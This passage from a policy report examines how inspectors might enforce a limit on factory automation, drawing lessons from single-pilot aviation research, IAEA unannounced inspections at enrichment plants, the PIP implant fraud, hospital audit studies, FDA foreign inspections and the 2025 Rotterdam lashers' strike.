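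The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work, with researchers from its German counterpart. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses the risks of the arrangement for cruise, in which the second pilot would be asleep for long stretches. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) deals with flights that have only one pilot. *Ancillary Report on Task 4* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) covers fatigue and boredom in the lone pilot, and how long sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, lasts. It can last half an hour or more, so the second pilot could still be groggy when taking over from a pilot who has had a heart attack.

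The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. The agency had already indicated in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, knows the work well but also has its members' jobs to protect. It welcomed the conclusion and listed the main dangers as workload, unnoticed errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security. It also argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot.

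This study found only that nobody has shown one pilot to be as safe as two. An autonomy regulator could easily misread that as evidence that airliners need two. The burden of proof lay with those who wanted fewer pilots, which makes sense for protecting passengers. Under a cap, the burden would have to move, because an operator could otherwise appear to depend on its staff just by failing to produce evidence that it could do without them.

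On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with its cabin pressure system set to manual, and the pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen as it climbed. The autopilot levelled off, followed the programmed route to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out, because nothing on board could land the aircraft without someone to set up the approach. It crashed nearly three hours after take-off, killing all 121 people on board.

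HTR-PM stayed safe without people but produced nothing, while the Helios aircraft kept flying after its pilots passed out, then crashed and killed everyone on board. The 737 would count as autonomous for almost three hours under a rule based on output, but under a rule based on safety it needed its pilots from the moment they lost consciousness. Automation can now land some small aircraft safely when the pilot can't. In 2020 Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, won approval for a system that chooses an airport and lands a light aircraft when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot has stopped responding.

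## Unannounced inspections at uranium enrichment plants

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can make material for nuclear weapons with the same machines if someone rearranges the pipes between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, therefore has to look for undeclared uses of declared equipment. An inspector enforcing an autonomy limit would face a similar problem at a factory that has declared all its machines but might be able to run them without its 40 operators. In both cases, the owner may also legitimately keep some secrets from the inspector.

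### From reactor fuel to weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to about 5%, and weapons usually about 90%. An enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each enrich the gas slightly. Pipes join the centrifuges into cascades, in parallel to handle more gas and in series to raise the enrichment further.

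A 1980s IAEA account of its inspections describes two ways to misuse an enrichment plant. The operator can re-pipe the cascades so that fewer centrifuges work in parallel and more in series, or pass the same gas through the plant several times in batches, which requires extra points for putting gas in and taking it out.

Boyer (2014) calculates in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that enriching uranium to 3.5%, the level used in reactor fuel, takes about 63% of the effort needed to reach 90%. He also modelled Iran's plant at Natanz as it then was, with 54 cascades of 164 centrifuges. Starting from reactor-grade gas, the plant would take 117 days and three more passes to produce highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount the IAEA thinks a bomb requires. The first pass would take 104 days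 and the last would take two.

Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help another country build a bomb. An inspector who learned too much could spread the capability that inspections are meant to contain. Most factories have only commercial secrets to protect, so enrichment plants are harder to inspect in this respect.

### The bargain over the cascade halls

For more than a decade, disputes over access to sensitive areas delayed agreement on how to inspect centrifuge plants, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). Inspectors at the few plants under IAEA safeguards stayed outside the cascade halls.

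The project that ended the dispute began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom and six countries with centrifuge technology: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes how the participants spent two and a half years on the problem before choosing "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the halls.

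In an American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied a plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and method, and narrowed them to ten strategies. In some, inspectors would walk the cascade hall with portable detectors every week or month. In others, they would rarely enter and would rely on radiation monitors on the roof or behind openings in the wall. Inspectors could learn the most from the floor of the hall, but access to it also exposed the most technology.

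One proposed compromise was for a plant employee to carry the inspectors' camera round the hall while they waited outside. Gordon and colleagues judged this impractical because the employee could easily mislead the inspectors about where the camera was or what it was measuring. A regulator who accepted a video tour of a factory would have the same problem. Keeping inspectors out altogether was no easier for the operator, because the IAEA would have had to surround the hall with a costly and intrusive system of seals and cameras.

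Under the agreed approach, the operator must admit inspectors within two hours of their request. Boyer gives a frequency of 4 to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. By contrast, Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides, gives notice periods of at least 24 hours or a week for ad hoc inspections under the standard agreement, and describes ordinary inspections as "hardly" surprising.

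An operator can put away a drawing or cover a machine in two hours, but the arrangement is based on the assumption that two hours is too short to undo a re-piped cascade. The number of visits depends on an estimate of how long the operator would need to convert the plant. The visits take little of the inspectors' time. In the IAEA's early example of an annual plan, twelve unannounced visits take 12 person-days, compared with 104 for the yearly stocktaking and ten interim inspections.

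Managed access means agreed limits on what inspectors see, so they can check a claim without learning secrets. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* suggests fixed inspection routes that show the pipes and keep proprietary technology out of view. Operators should use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area can't protect the secret. Sensitive documents can stay on site in a store that both the IAEA and the state have sealed.

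These inspections work because inspectors need to know how the pipes connect, which they can find out without learning how a centrifuge works inside. They check that nobody has added pipes that leave the cascade area, changed the declared layout or installed new points for feeding or withdrawing gas.

### What each check detects

Inspectors combine the walk through the hall with several other checks, each of which misses something:

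| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the plant with its declared design | Undeclared pipes, feed points or capacity | Changes between visits |
| Measuring radiation from cascade pipes | Gas above the declared enrichment at that moment | Earlier misuse |
| Environmental samples | Traces of past or present enrichment above the declared level | Extra production at the normal level |
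| Seals | Someone opening a valve, container or instrument | Routes that have no seal |
| Cameras | Movement of cylinders, tampering with equipment | Anything out of view |
| Weighing and sampling uranium | Missing material, wrong enrichment | Losses smaller than the measurement error |

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, must send the IAEA design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build, and must do the same for modifications. Inspectors may visit before the builders pour any concrete. Later they walk through the plant with detailed plans and look for features missing from them.

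They also list the equipment the plant cannot operate without, such as centrifuges, vacuum pumps and special power supplies. The IAEA considers the plant capable of enrichment from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that it has gone or no longer works. An autonomy law could copy this rule and count a factory as able to run without people while the necessary robots were on site, even if they were still in their crates.

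Seals are of limited use in the cascade hall because the operator needs access to much of the equipment. Inspectors can still put them on flanges and on valves that should stay open or closed. Elsewhere, inspectors can seal a cylinder so that they don't have to measure its contents again at every visit.

The IAEA has used environmental sampling in cascade halls since 1996. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses tiny uranium particles that escaped from the equipment. The particles can persist for a long time, so a sample can reveal what the plant did before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA's early account lists "restoration before inspections" as a way to conceal the production of weapons material. An operator who tries this must now remove the particles as well as return the pipes to their old positions.

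The dust can also mislead inspectors. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and the IAEA later attributed much of the contamination to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. A plant that makes extra reactor fuel from undeclared uranium also produces particles with the enrichment that inspectors expect. Violations of an autonomy limit could be similarly hard to detect, since a plant that is allowed to run unattended for eight hours but does so for twelve would look much like a compliant one.

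The checks complemented each other at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain. During an unannounced inspection in January 2023, inspectors found two cascades connected in a way substantially different from what Iran had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, above the declared maximum of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process, and the IAEA later said that it had no further questions about the particles. The visit shows that surprise inspections can detect changes to the piping, though this operator may not have tried hard to hide them.

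Some plants also use a "mailbox", a record whose entries the operator can't later change, which inspectors check through short-notice visits. Soon after filling or disconnecting a cylinder, the operator enters its details in the mailbox and keeps the cylinder on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and choose which cylinders to measure. The operator doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose, so any false entry risks being detected.

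### The arithmetic of coming back

If each visit has an independent chance p of finding a breach, the chance that n visits all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, four visits find the breach 59% of the time and twelve find it 93% of the time.

Boyer's estimate for Natanz gives a way to choose p. If the misuse lasts 117 days and inspectors who arrive during it always notice, a visit on a random day of that year has a 32% chance of detecting it, so p is about 0.32. An operator who already had uranium enriched to about 19% would need only the last two passes, which take 13 days, and p would fall to about 0.036.

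| Situation | Chance per visit | Four visits | Twelve visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse lasting 117 days | 0.32 | 79% | 99% |
| The example above | 0.2 | 59% | 93% |
| Misuse lasting 13 days | 0.036 | 14% | 35% |
| Nearly perfect concealment | 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Faster conversion therefore requires many more visits. The IAEA acknowledges that some modern plants could make weapons material sooner than was assumed when the original approach was designed, and has added measures such as continuous monitoring of gas flow and enrichment.

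The formula overstates the chance of detection when the same method of concealment can defeat every inspection. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an operator's method defeats everything the inspectors do, and a 30% chance that it is an ordinary one, which inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting on each visit. The average chance of detection per visit is then 6%. If the visits were independent, inspectors would have a 52% chance of finding the breach in twelve visits and would almost certainly find it in a hundred. The actual chances are 28% and 30%, because extra visits help only if the concealment is the ordinary kind.

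This also makes a clean record weaker evidence of compliance. An inspector who starts with a 50% probability that a plant is cheating and finds nothing in twelve visits should lower that probability to about 6% if the visits are independent with p = 0.2, but only to about 42% under the 70% assumption. Doubling the number of visits would barely reduce the 42% further.

Inspectors would do better to change their method between visits. A swipe sample may still reveal re-piping that an operator reverses before every walk through the hall, because the two checks fail for different reasons. Inspectors would likewise learn much less from emptying a factory twelve times than from emptying it twice and using the other visits to check things the operator can't rearrange in the same way.

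### Sites that nobody declared

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes the programme as running alongside Iraq's open nuclear research, and partly near it. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with large electromagnets at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya. Inspectors had visited the declared sites for years but had no routine right to inspect undeclared buildings nearby.

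In the formula, p was zero for a breach at Tarmiya, however often inspectors visited the declared sites. Centrifuges make secret plants harder to find, because they use about a fiftieth as much electricity as the older gaseous diffusion method and fit into a much smaller building. Boyer calculates that a secret plant with 2,900 centrifuges could make enough material for a bomb in about five months, using only part of a single 2.5-tonne cylinder of reactor-grade gas.

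The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see undeclared places, normally with 24 hours' notice, but sometimes with only two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They may also collect environmental samples outside declared sites.

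States can ask for managed access under the protocol. The version the UK government (2024) published commits the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, and to limit its activities to the minimum the purpose requires.

With this wider access, the IAEA can reach a conclusion about a whole country. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that at the end of 2020 the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in 72 countries. The conclusion rests on satellite images, trade data and other information as well as visits, so it is necessarily less certain than a count of cylinders.

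Inspectors enforcing an autonomy limit would also need to look beyond declared sites. A firm could keep 40 people busy at its declared factory while robots ran a second line in a rented warehouse. An inspector at the factory would correctly find that it depended on its staff, and would have nothing to report. Secret enrichment at least requires a source of uranium, whereas a warehouse full of general-purpose robots may need only parts and electricity that any business can buy.

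### Iran after June 2025

The IAEA can't enter a country by force, so much of the inspection system depends on consent. Iran stopped the extra inspections under the Additional Protocol in February 2021. According to USIP's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, Iran's parliament had ordered this after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, so the visit did not take place. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that no inspector has seen the plant since, and that the agency has not confirmed where it is.

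The United States joined the attacks, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA by law. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station on 27 and 28 August, according to IAEA (2025). In September the agency and Iran reached an agreement in Cairo, but Iran International's *Iran says no IAEA access yet, warns pact hinges on avoiding snapback* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign minister said a day later that the agreement did not by itself give inspectors access. TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that by November inspectors had visited sites the bombing had spared.

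A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim accord, which Grossi interpreted as giving his inspectors access, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Two days earlier an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them, The Jerusalem Post reports. In September inspectors visited Bushehr again, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

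The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Five days later Grossi said that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium about 18 months earlier. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had just ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

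The last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing started. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how much Iran has now, and that the inability to verify the stock is not evidence of diversion. Iran says its programme is peaceful, and the bombing gave it a reason other than hiding diversion to keep the location of its material secret.

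Gaps in safeguards can last for years. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the IAEA has not been able to apply any safeguards in North Korea since April 2009 and has had to rely on satellite images and published information.

A domestic regulator is better placed than international inspectors because it can close a factory that refuses entry, much as American regulators refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. An international limit on automation would have the same problem as inspections in Iran, especially if each government suspected the others of building robot factories for war. If inspections resumed after a long gap, nuclear inspectors could at least try to find and weigh the uranium, but factory inspectors would have no comparable way to measure how much engineers had learned about running a factory without people.

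### Pipes and software

Re-piping a cascade takes time and leaves physical evidence, because someone has to cut or reconnect pipes and the gas flowing through them deposits particles. An operator who wants a factory to run without people may only need to change a setting or load a program from a remote server, and could reverse the change before the inspector got through the gate. Two hours' notice would then be far too long. More frequent visits, or even resident inspectors, would not reveal a capacity to run without people that the operator held in reserve.

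The IAEA's methods are best suited to finding the machines that automation software would control. An inspector with the plant's drawings could look for undeclared robots and conveyors on a surprise visit, and a robot in a store room is at least as easy to recognise as an extra valve among thousands of pipes. The chance of detection per visit might be quite high for a plant that would need new machines to run without staff, but close to zero for one that already has the machines and employs people to do some of the work those machines could do.

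Seals could help with machines that a plant owns but is not allowed to use. For example, an inspector could seal a robot's power connection, and a broken seal would show that somebody had used the robot or prepared to. Inspectors would discover this only at their next visit, unless the seal also sent an alarm.

The mailbox system would also suit automated factories fairly well. The operator could record every few hours which tasks people had done and when they had stepped in to help a machine, in a form nobody could edit afterwards. An inspector arriving without warning could compare a few entries with camera footage or machine logs. This would expose an operator who recorded work that people hadn't done, but it would miss one who paid people to do unnecessary work.

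Inspectors can check an enrichment plant by accounting for its uranium. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so what goes into the plant must come out or remain inside, and a shortfall larger than the measurement error needs an explanation. This method has no close equivalent for checking whether a factory needs its workers, because a factory that uses 320 hours of human work a day can have the same output whether it needs all of those hours or none.

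Managed access would also be harder to arrange for software. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can look at the pipes without seeing inside the centrifuges. But in an automated factory, the program that directs the robots may be both the evidence the inspector needs and the operator's most valuable secret.

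## Surprise audits of medical device makers and hospitals

Nuclear inspectors rely on surprise, but they can't easily measure how much it adds, because nobody knows what they missed. Health regulators have better evidence, including a randomised trial of hospital inspections with and without notice, and a fraud that went undetected through years of scheduled audits.

### The drums at La Seyne

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants on the south coast of France. Its approved filling was a medical-grade silicone gel from the supplier NuSil. For about a decade PIP filled most of its silicone implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone oil.

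PIP chose its own certifier, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German patient's claim against TÜV. According to its judgment, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the unapproved material before the auditors came. The court held that the rules at the time did not oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that a device might not comply.

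The French medicines agency, ANSM (called AFSSAPS until 2012), reviewed its own part in the affair in *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). Its inspectors found a significant number of discrepancies at PIP in June 2001 but accepted the company's answers. Samples passed testing, and the inspectors did not return for almost nine years.

Surgeons eventually drew attention to PIP. Health professionals sent the agency 34 reports about its implants in 2008, including 21 ruptures, and 41 in 2009, including 29 ruptures. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. Someone also denounced the company. The agency summoned PIP's managers in late 2009, found some of their answers inconsistent, and ordered an inspection for March 2010.

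The agency told PIP that the inspectors were coming. One of them, the chemical engineer Jean-Christophe Born, later testified that they did not suspect fraud and only wanted to understand the ruptures, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. But they had a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil. On the first day they read the design file and toured production rooms that looked normal. On the second, at another PIP site in La Seyne-sur-Mer, they saw through the fence containers labelled with a raw material they didn't recognise. When they walked through the gate a few minutes later, the labels were gone.

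The inspectors eventually found other labels, for an industrial oil named Silop. Managers claimed that they had used the oil to make about a thousand samples. The inspectors estimated the quantity of oil at nine tonnes, or about nine kilograms per sample. The agency suspended sales and use of the implants within two weeks.

An announced inspection exposed PIP, although eight announced audits had not. Born admitted that he might have found nothing without the photograph. ANSM also saw no obvious reason to think that even an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud earlier. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, since it had not inspected PIP for nine years. But the missing labels support its conclusion to some extent, because they show how quickly PIP's staff could react to visitors already at the fence.

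Inspectors would probably have learned more from PIP's purchase records than from another tour of its factory. A company that sells tens of thousands of implants must buy enough approved gel to fill them. ANSM recommended that inspectors always compare raw materials with finished products during surprise inspections, and that they look at what a firm pays for its materials, since a low price can indicate a poor substitute. Testing the product could also have exposed the problem, since the vast majority of the PIP gels that the French authorities analysed in 2010 did not comply.

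An inspector enforcing an autonomy limit could not test the product in this way, because a machine makes the same part whether the hall is empty or 40 people are watching.

### Europe's rule on unannounced audits

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) asked notified bodies to visit device makers without warning at least once every third year, and more often for high-risk products or where they had grounds for suspicion. Under the recommendation, at least two auditors should spend at least a day on site. They should take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, check it against the maker's technical file, trace its critical materials and test it if necessary. They should also closely examine two critical processes, one likely to go wrong and one particularly important for safety.

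Under the recommendation, manufacturers should sign visa invitations with the date left blank, so that auditors who need a visa can still arrive unexpectedly. They should also tell the notified body when they won't be making the product, since an auditor learns little from an idle line. Notified bodies should refuse to work with a manufacturer unless they have access to every critical subcontractor, however long the chain of contracts, and their contract with the manufacturer should let them withdraw if they lose that access. One weakness is that the manufacturer writes the procedure auditors use to test the device, although the notified body must validate it first.

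The recommendation was not binding, but notified bodies acted on it. BSI, a British notified body, began unannounced audits on 1 April 2014, every two years for high-risk devices and every three for the rest (BSI, *Enews*, 2014). The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made such audits compulsory but allowed up to five years between them. For the highest-risk devices, auditors must also, where appropriate, compare the quantities of parts and materials with the quantity of finished products, the check that could have caught PIP.

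In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rule:

| | 2013 recommendation | Regulation in force | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | at least every 3 years | at least every 5 years | only if safety data raise concerns or an authority asks |
| Notice | none | none | none or short |
| Testing of samples | where necessary | required | optional |
| Routine audits | every year | every year | every year, or every 2 years for firms with a good record |

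The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to cut costs it considers out of proportion to the risks, and to stop manufacturers from withdrawing useful products. The law firm Morgan Lewis predicts in *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) that companies will welcome the changes. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that certifiers (notified bodies) could then concentrate on the riskier cases. The European consumer organisation BEUC objects in *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) that auditors should not need a cause for a surprise visit. The notified bodies' association, Team-NB, offers a compromise in *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), under which a risk level would set how often each manufacturer gets announced and unannounced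 audits.

The only visit that exposed PIP's fraud was prompted by a specific cause, which supports the Commission. But that cause took years to appear. Until 2009, doctors reported ruptures of PIP's implants at a similar rate to those of other makers. After the scandal broke, reports arrived at a much higher rate, and many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009 that had gone unreported. A rule that waits for safety data therefore relies on busy surgeons to report problems promptly.

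The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other countries. This saves work but can carry one auditor's mistake into later assessments, and eight audits of PIP repeated the same mistake. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

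Inspecting only for cause would work less well for enforcing an autonomy limit than it does for implants. A factory that could secretly run without its staff injures nobody and prompts no complaints, so inspectors might never have a reason to visit.

### A trial in Danish hospitals

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, invited every public hospital in Denmark to take part in a trial, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to surveys without notice and 11 to announced ones. They also randomly assigned nine professional surveyors to teams, which scored each hospital on 113 indicators from the national accreditation programme. The indicators covered the hospital's organisation, patient care from admission to discharge, and patient safety.

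The researchers expected the hospitals given surprise audits to do worse, but across 16,202 measurements, compliance in the two groups differed by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.5 points in one direction to 1.3 in the other, so a large effect is unlikely.

One explanation is that notice didn't help the hospitals much. Managers can tidy a ward or update a policy document in a few weeks, but it is harder to change how thousands of nurses and doctors identify patients or hand them over at the end of a shift. If the surveyors mostly scored habits like these, they would have found much the same on any day. Another is that the hospitals surveyed without notice had also prepared, because they had all agreed to join the trial and knew that surveyors might turn up.

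Unlike PIP, the hospitals in the trial weren't hiding anything, as far as anyone knows. Ordinary shortcomings can't be moved out of sight like drums, and a hospital can't conceal a problem it doesn't know about. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that surprise adds little to an audit of honest organisations, but weak evidence about dishonest ones.

It also matters whether the scores measure anything important. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of accreditation and patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and none reported overall harm. Some studies linked better compliance with the standards to lower death rates, while others found no link.

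### Fewer deaths while the surveyors watch

In the United States, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most hospitals, surveys them without notice about every 18 to 36 months, usually for several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits to see whether care changes when outsiders are watching.

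They studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The patients and their treatments were similar, and the hospitals had not chosen the survey dates, so the comparison comes fairly close to an experiment.

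| Patients who died within 30 days | Survey weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points |

If the surveys caused the difference, about 290 fewer patients died than would have in ordinary weeks (confidence interval about 25 to 540). To check for chance, the researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the results from the shuffled dates.

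It is unclear why mortality fell during the inspections. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, kept them as long, and did no better on the other measures studied, such as *Clostridium difficile* infections. The researchers suggest that staff pay closer attention when they know they are being watched. Mortality returned to normal afterwards, so any change in what staff did was temporary.

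The study shows a limit to surprise visits that the Danish trial could not. Once the surveyors reach the front desk, everyone in the building knows they are there, and staff are on their best behaviour. At a capped factory, workers who know an inspector is present might help machines that they would normally leave alone, especially if their jobs depend on the result.

An inspector should therefore collect evidence about the days before the visit. The first few minutes mattered at La Seyne, so on arrival one team member could copy the control system's logs while another goes straight to the production floor, before anyone has time to prepare.

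### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects American drug factories mostly without notice but has usually told foreign ones in advance. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that foreign manufacturers could get up to 12 weeks' notice. Inspectors also often relied on translators the factory supplied, so the factory could influence what they heard as well as what they saw.

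The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India from 2014 to 2015. *Bottle of Lies* (2019), journalist Katherine Eban's investigation of the generic drug industry, reports that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%. In one case it describes, inspectors expected on a Monday arrived on the Sunday and found staff backdating documents. The FDA ended the trial and went back to routinely giving notice.

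The 60% rise probably overstates the effect of surprise, because the FDA did not assign factories at random and the inspectors who ran the programme may have been more determined than their colleagues. Still, advance notice helps to conceal breaches like the backdating, and a visit on the planned day would probably have missed it.

In 2022 Congress told the FDA to run a new pilot and evaluate the effect of giving notice. On 6 May 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on pilots in India and China. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms were warned in advance. This suggests that foreign factories have more problems, but it doesn't show how many more problems unannounced inspections would find. Results from the expanded programme will also be hard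 to interpret if the FDA chooses factories it already distrusts for surprise visits.

### Staff for a day, software for years

A surprise inspection helps if the operator needs more time to hide a breach than the inspector allows. A drug factory can backdate a file over a weekend, so 12 weeks' notice makes the inspection much weaker. The Danish hospitals could probably have changed little in 12 weeks, so notice made no measurable difference.

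An operator that has notice of an inspection can easily bring in idle staff. Suppose it declares 40 people per shift but needs only six. Before an announced visit, it could hire 34 agency workers per shift, give them overalls and sit them in front of screens. That takes about a day, so even the "short notice" in the Commission's proposal would be too long. If inspectors came with notice four times a year for a week each, the operator would have to pay the extra workers for only four weeks. If inspectors could come unannounced on any day, it would have to pay them for all 52 weeks or risk discovery.

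Surprise audits would therefore remove most of the savings for a firm that broke the limit to cut its wage bill, but they would hardly affect one that could run without people and was holding that ability in reserve.

Inspectors can use records to detect staff brought in for a day, even when they have given notice. Thirty-four temporary workers would have no training history and would not appear in last month's payroll or door records. An operator could forge these files, but that takes longer than hiring people and leaves more room for mistakes. A surprise visit makes forgery harder because the inspector gets the files before anyone has had time to rewrite them.

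If an operator says that people in another city run the plant, the inspector also needs the right to enter their office unannounced, much as the 2013 recommendation gives auditors access to subcontractors. Ideally, a second team would arrive there at the same time as the first reaches the plant.

Surprise visits, like repeated ones, would hardly help inspectors find software that the operator has switched off. PIP hid its oil better from auditors than from the people who worked with it, and the same would probably be true of disabled software. An inspector is more likely to hear about such software from an engineer who helped write it than to find it on a tour.

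Choosing the day carefully could still help if the operator sometimes uses the software. Auditors of medical devices aim for unpredictable dates, but an inspector enforcing an autonomy limit should favour days when the operator is most tempted to run without people, such as Christmas night or the middle of a flu epidemic. If a plant claims to need 40 people but keeps up its output on a night when 15 come to work, that night is better evidence of how many people it needs than a year of visits on ordinary weekdays.

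## What happened when staff left: strikes, lockouts and a sealed data centre

Strikes and lockouts, in which the employer keeps workers out, regularly leave plants without most of their workers overnight. Each is an unplanned staff-withdrawal test. It can last far longer than a ship's formal unattended trial at sea, and it shows what happened to output, which a reactor owner's strike plan can only predict. But the results are harder to interpret than those of a designed test, because some people nearly always stay and other things change at the same time.

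### Container lashers in Rotterdam

Lashers secure containers to a ship's deck and release them in port. In Rotterdam they work for two firms hired by the container terminals, International Lashing Services and Matrans Marine Services. All employees of both firms stopped work at 3:15 pm on 8 October 2025, according to their union's statement in Maritime Professional's *Harbor Pilots Protest Pension Reforms, Rotterdam Port Container Traffic Disrupted* (2025). The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), to which the union belongs, puts their number at 700 in *Court intervenes in Rotterdam's biggest ever lasher strike* (2025).

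Rotterdam's container terminals are among the most automated in the world. At the newest ones, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, automated cranes stack them, and operators control the quay cranes from an office. Even so, a strike by lashers had mostly halted container operations by that afternoon, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remain at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025). The shipping line Maersk warned customers that the strike affected all four main terminals.

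Most other people stayed at work. Maersk reported that the terminals' infrastructure, tugs and pilots remained operational (*Rotterdam Containerships Brought to Halt by Lashers' Strike*, 2025). Hutchison Ports, which runs one of the terminals, said that it was still handling barges, trains and lorries, because these need no lashing (press release quoted in Axxess International's *Rotterdam Labor Dispute Causes Renewed Port Delays Across Northern Europe*, 2025). Output fell to almost nothing at the quay within hours but held up at the terminal gate, at least at first, probably because the yard still contained boxes that ships had delivered before the strike.

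A court suspended the strike from 7 am on 13 October, about 112 hours after it began, so that the lashers could clear the backlog. A port spokesperson said the normal volume is 17,000 full import containers a day, according to Maritime Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025). If none moved during the strike, about 79,000 were late by the time work resumed. The port expected the backlog to last until the end of October. The strike mostly delayed the work, so the port's total for October would probably fall much less than its total for the week of the strike.

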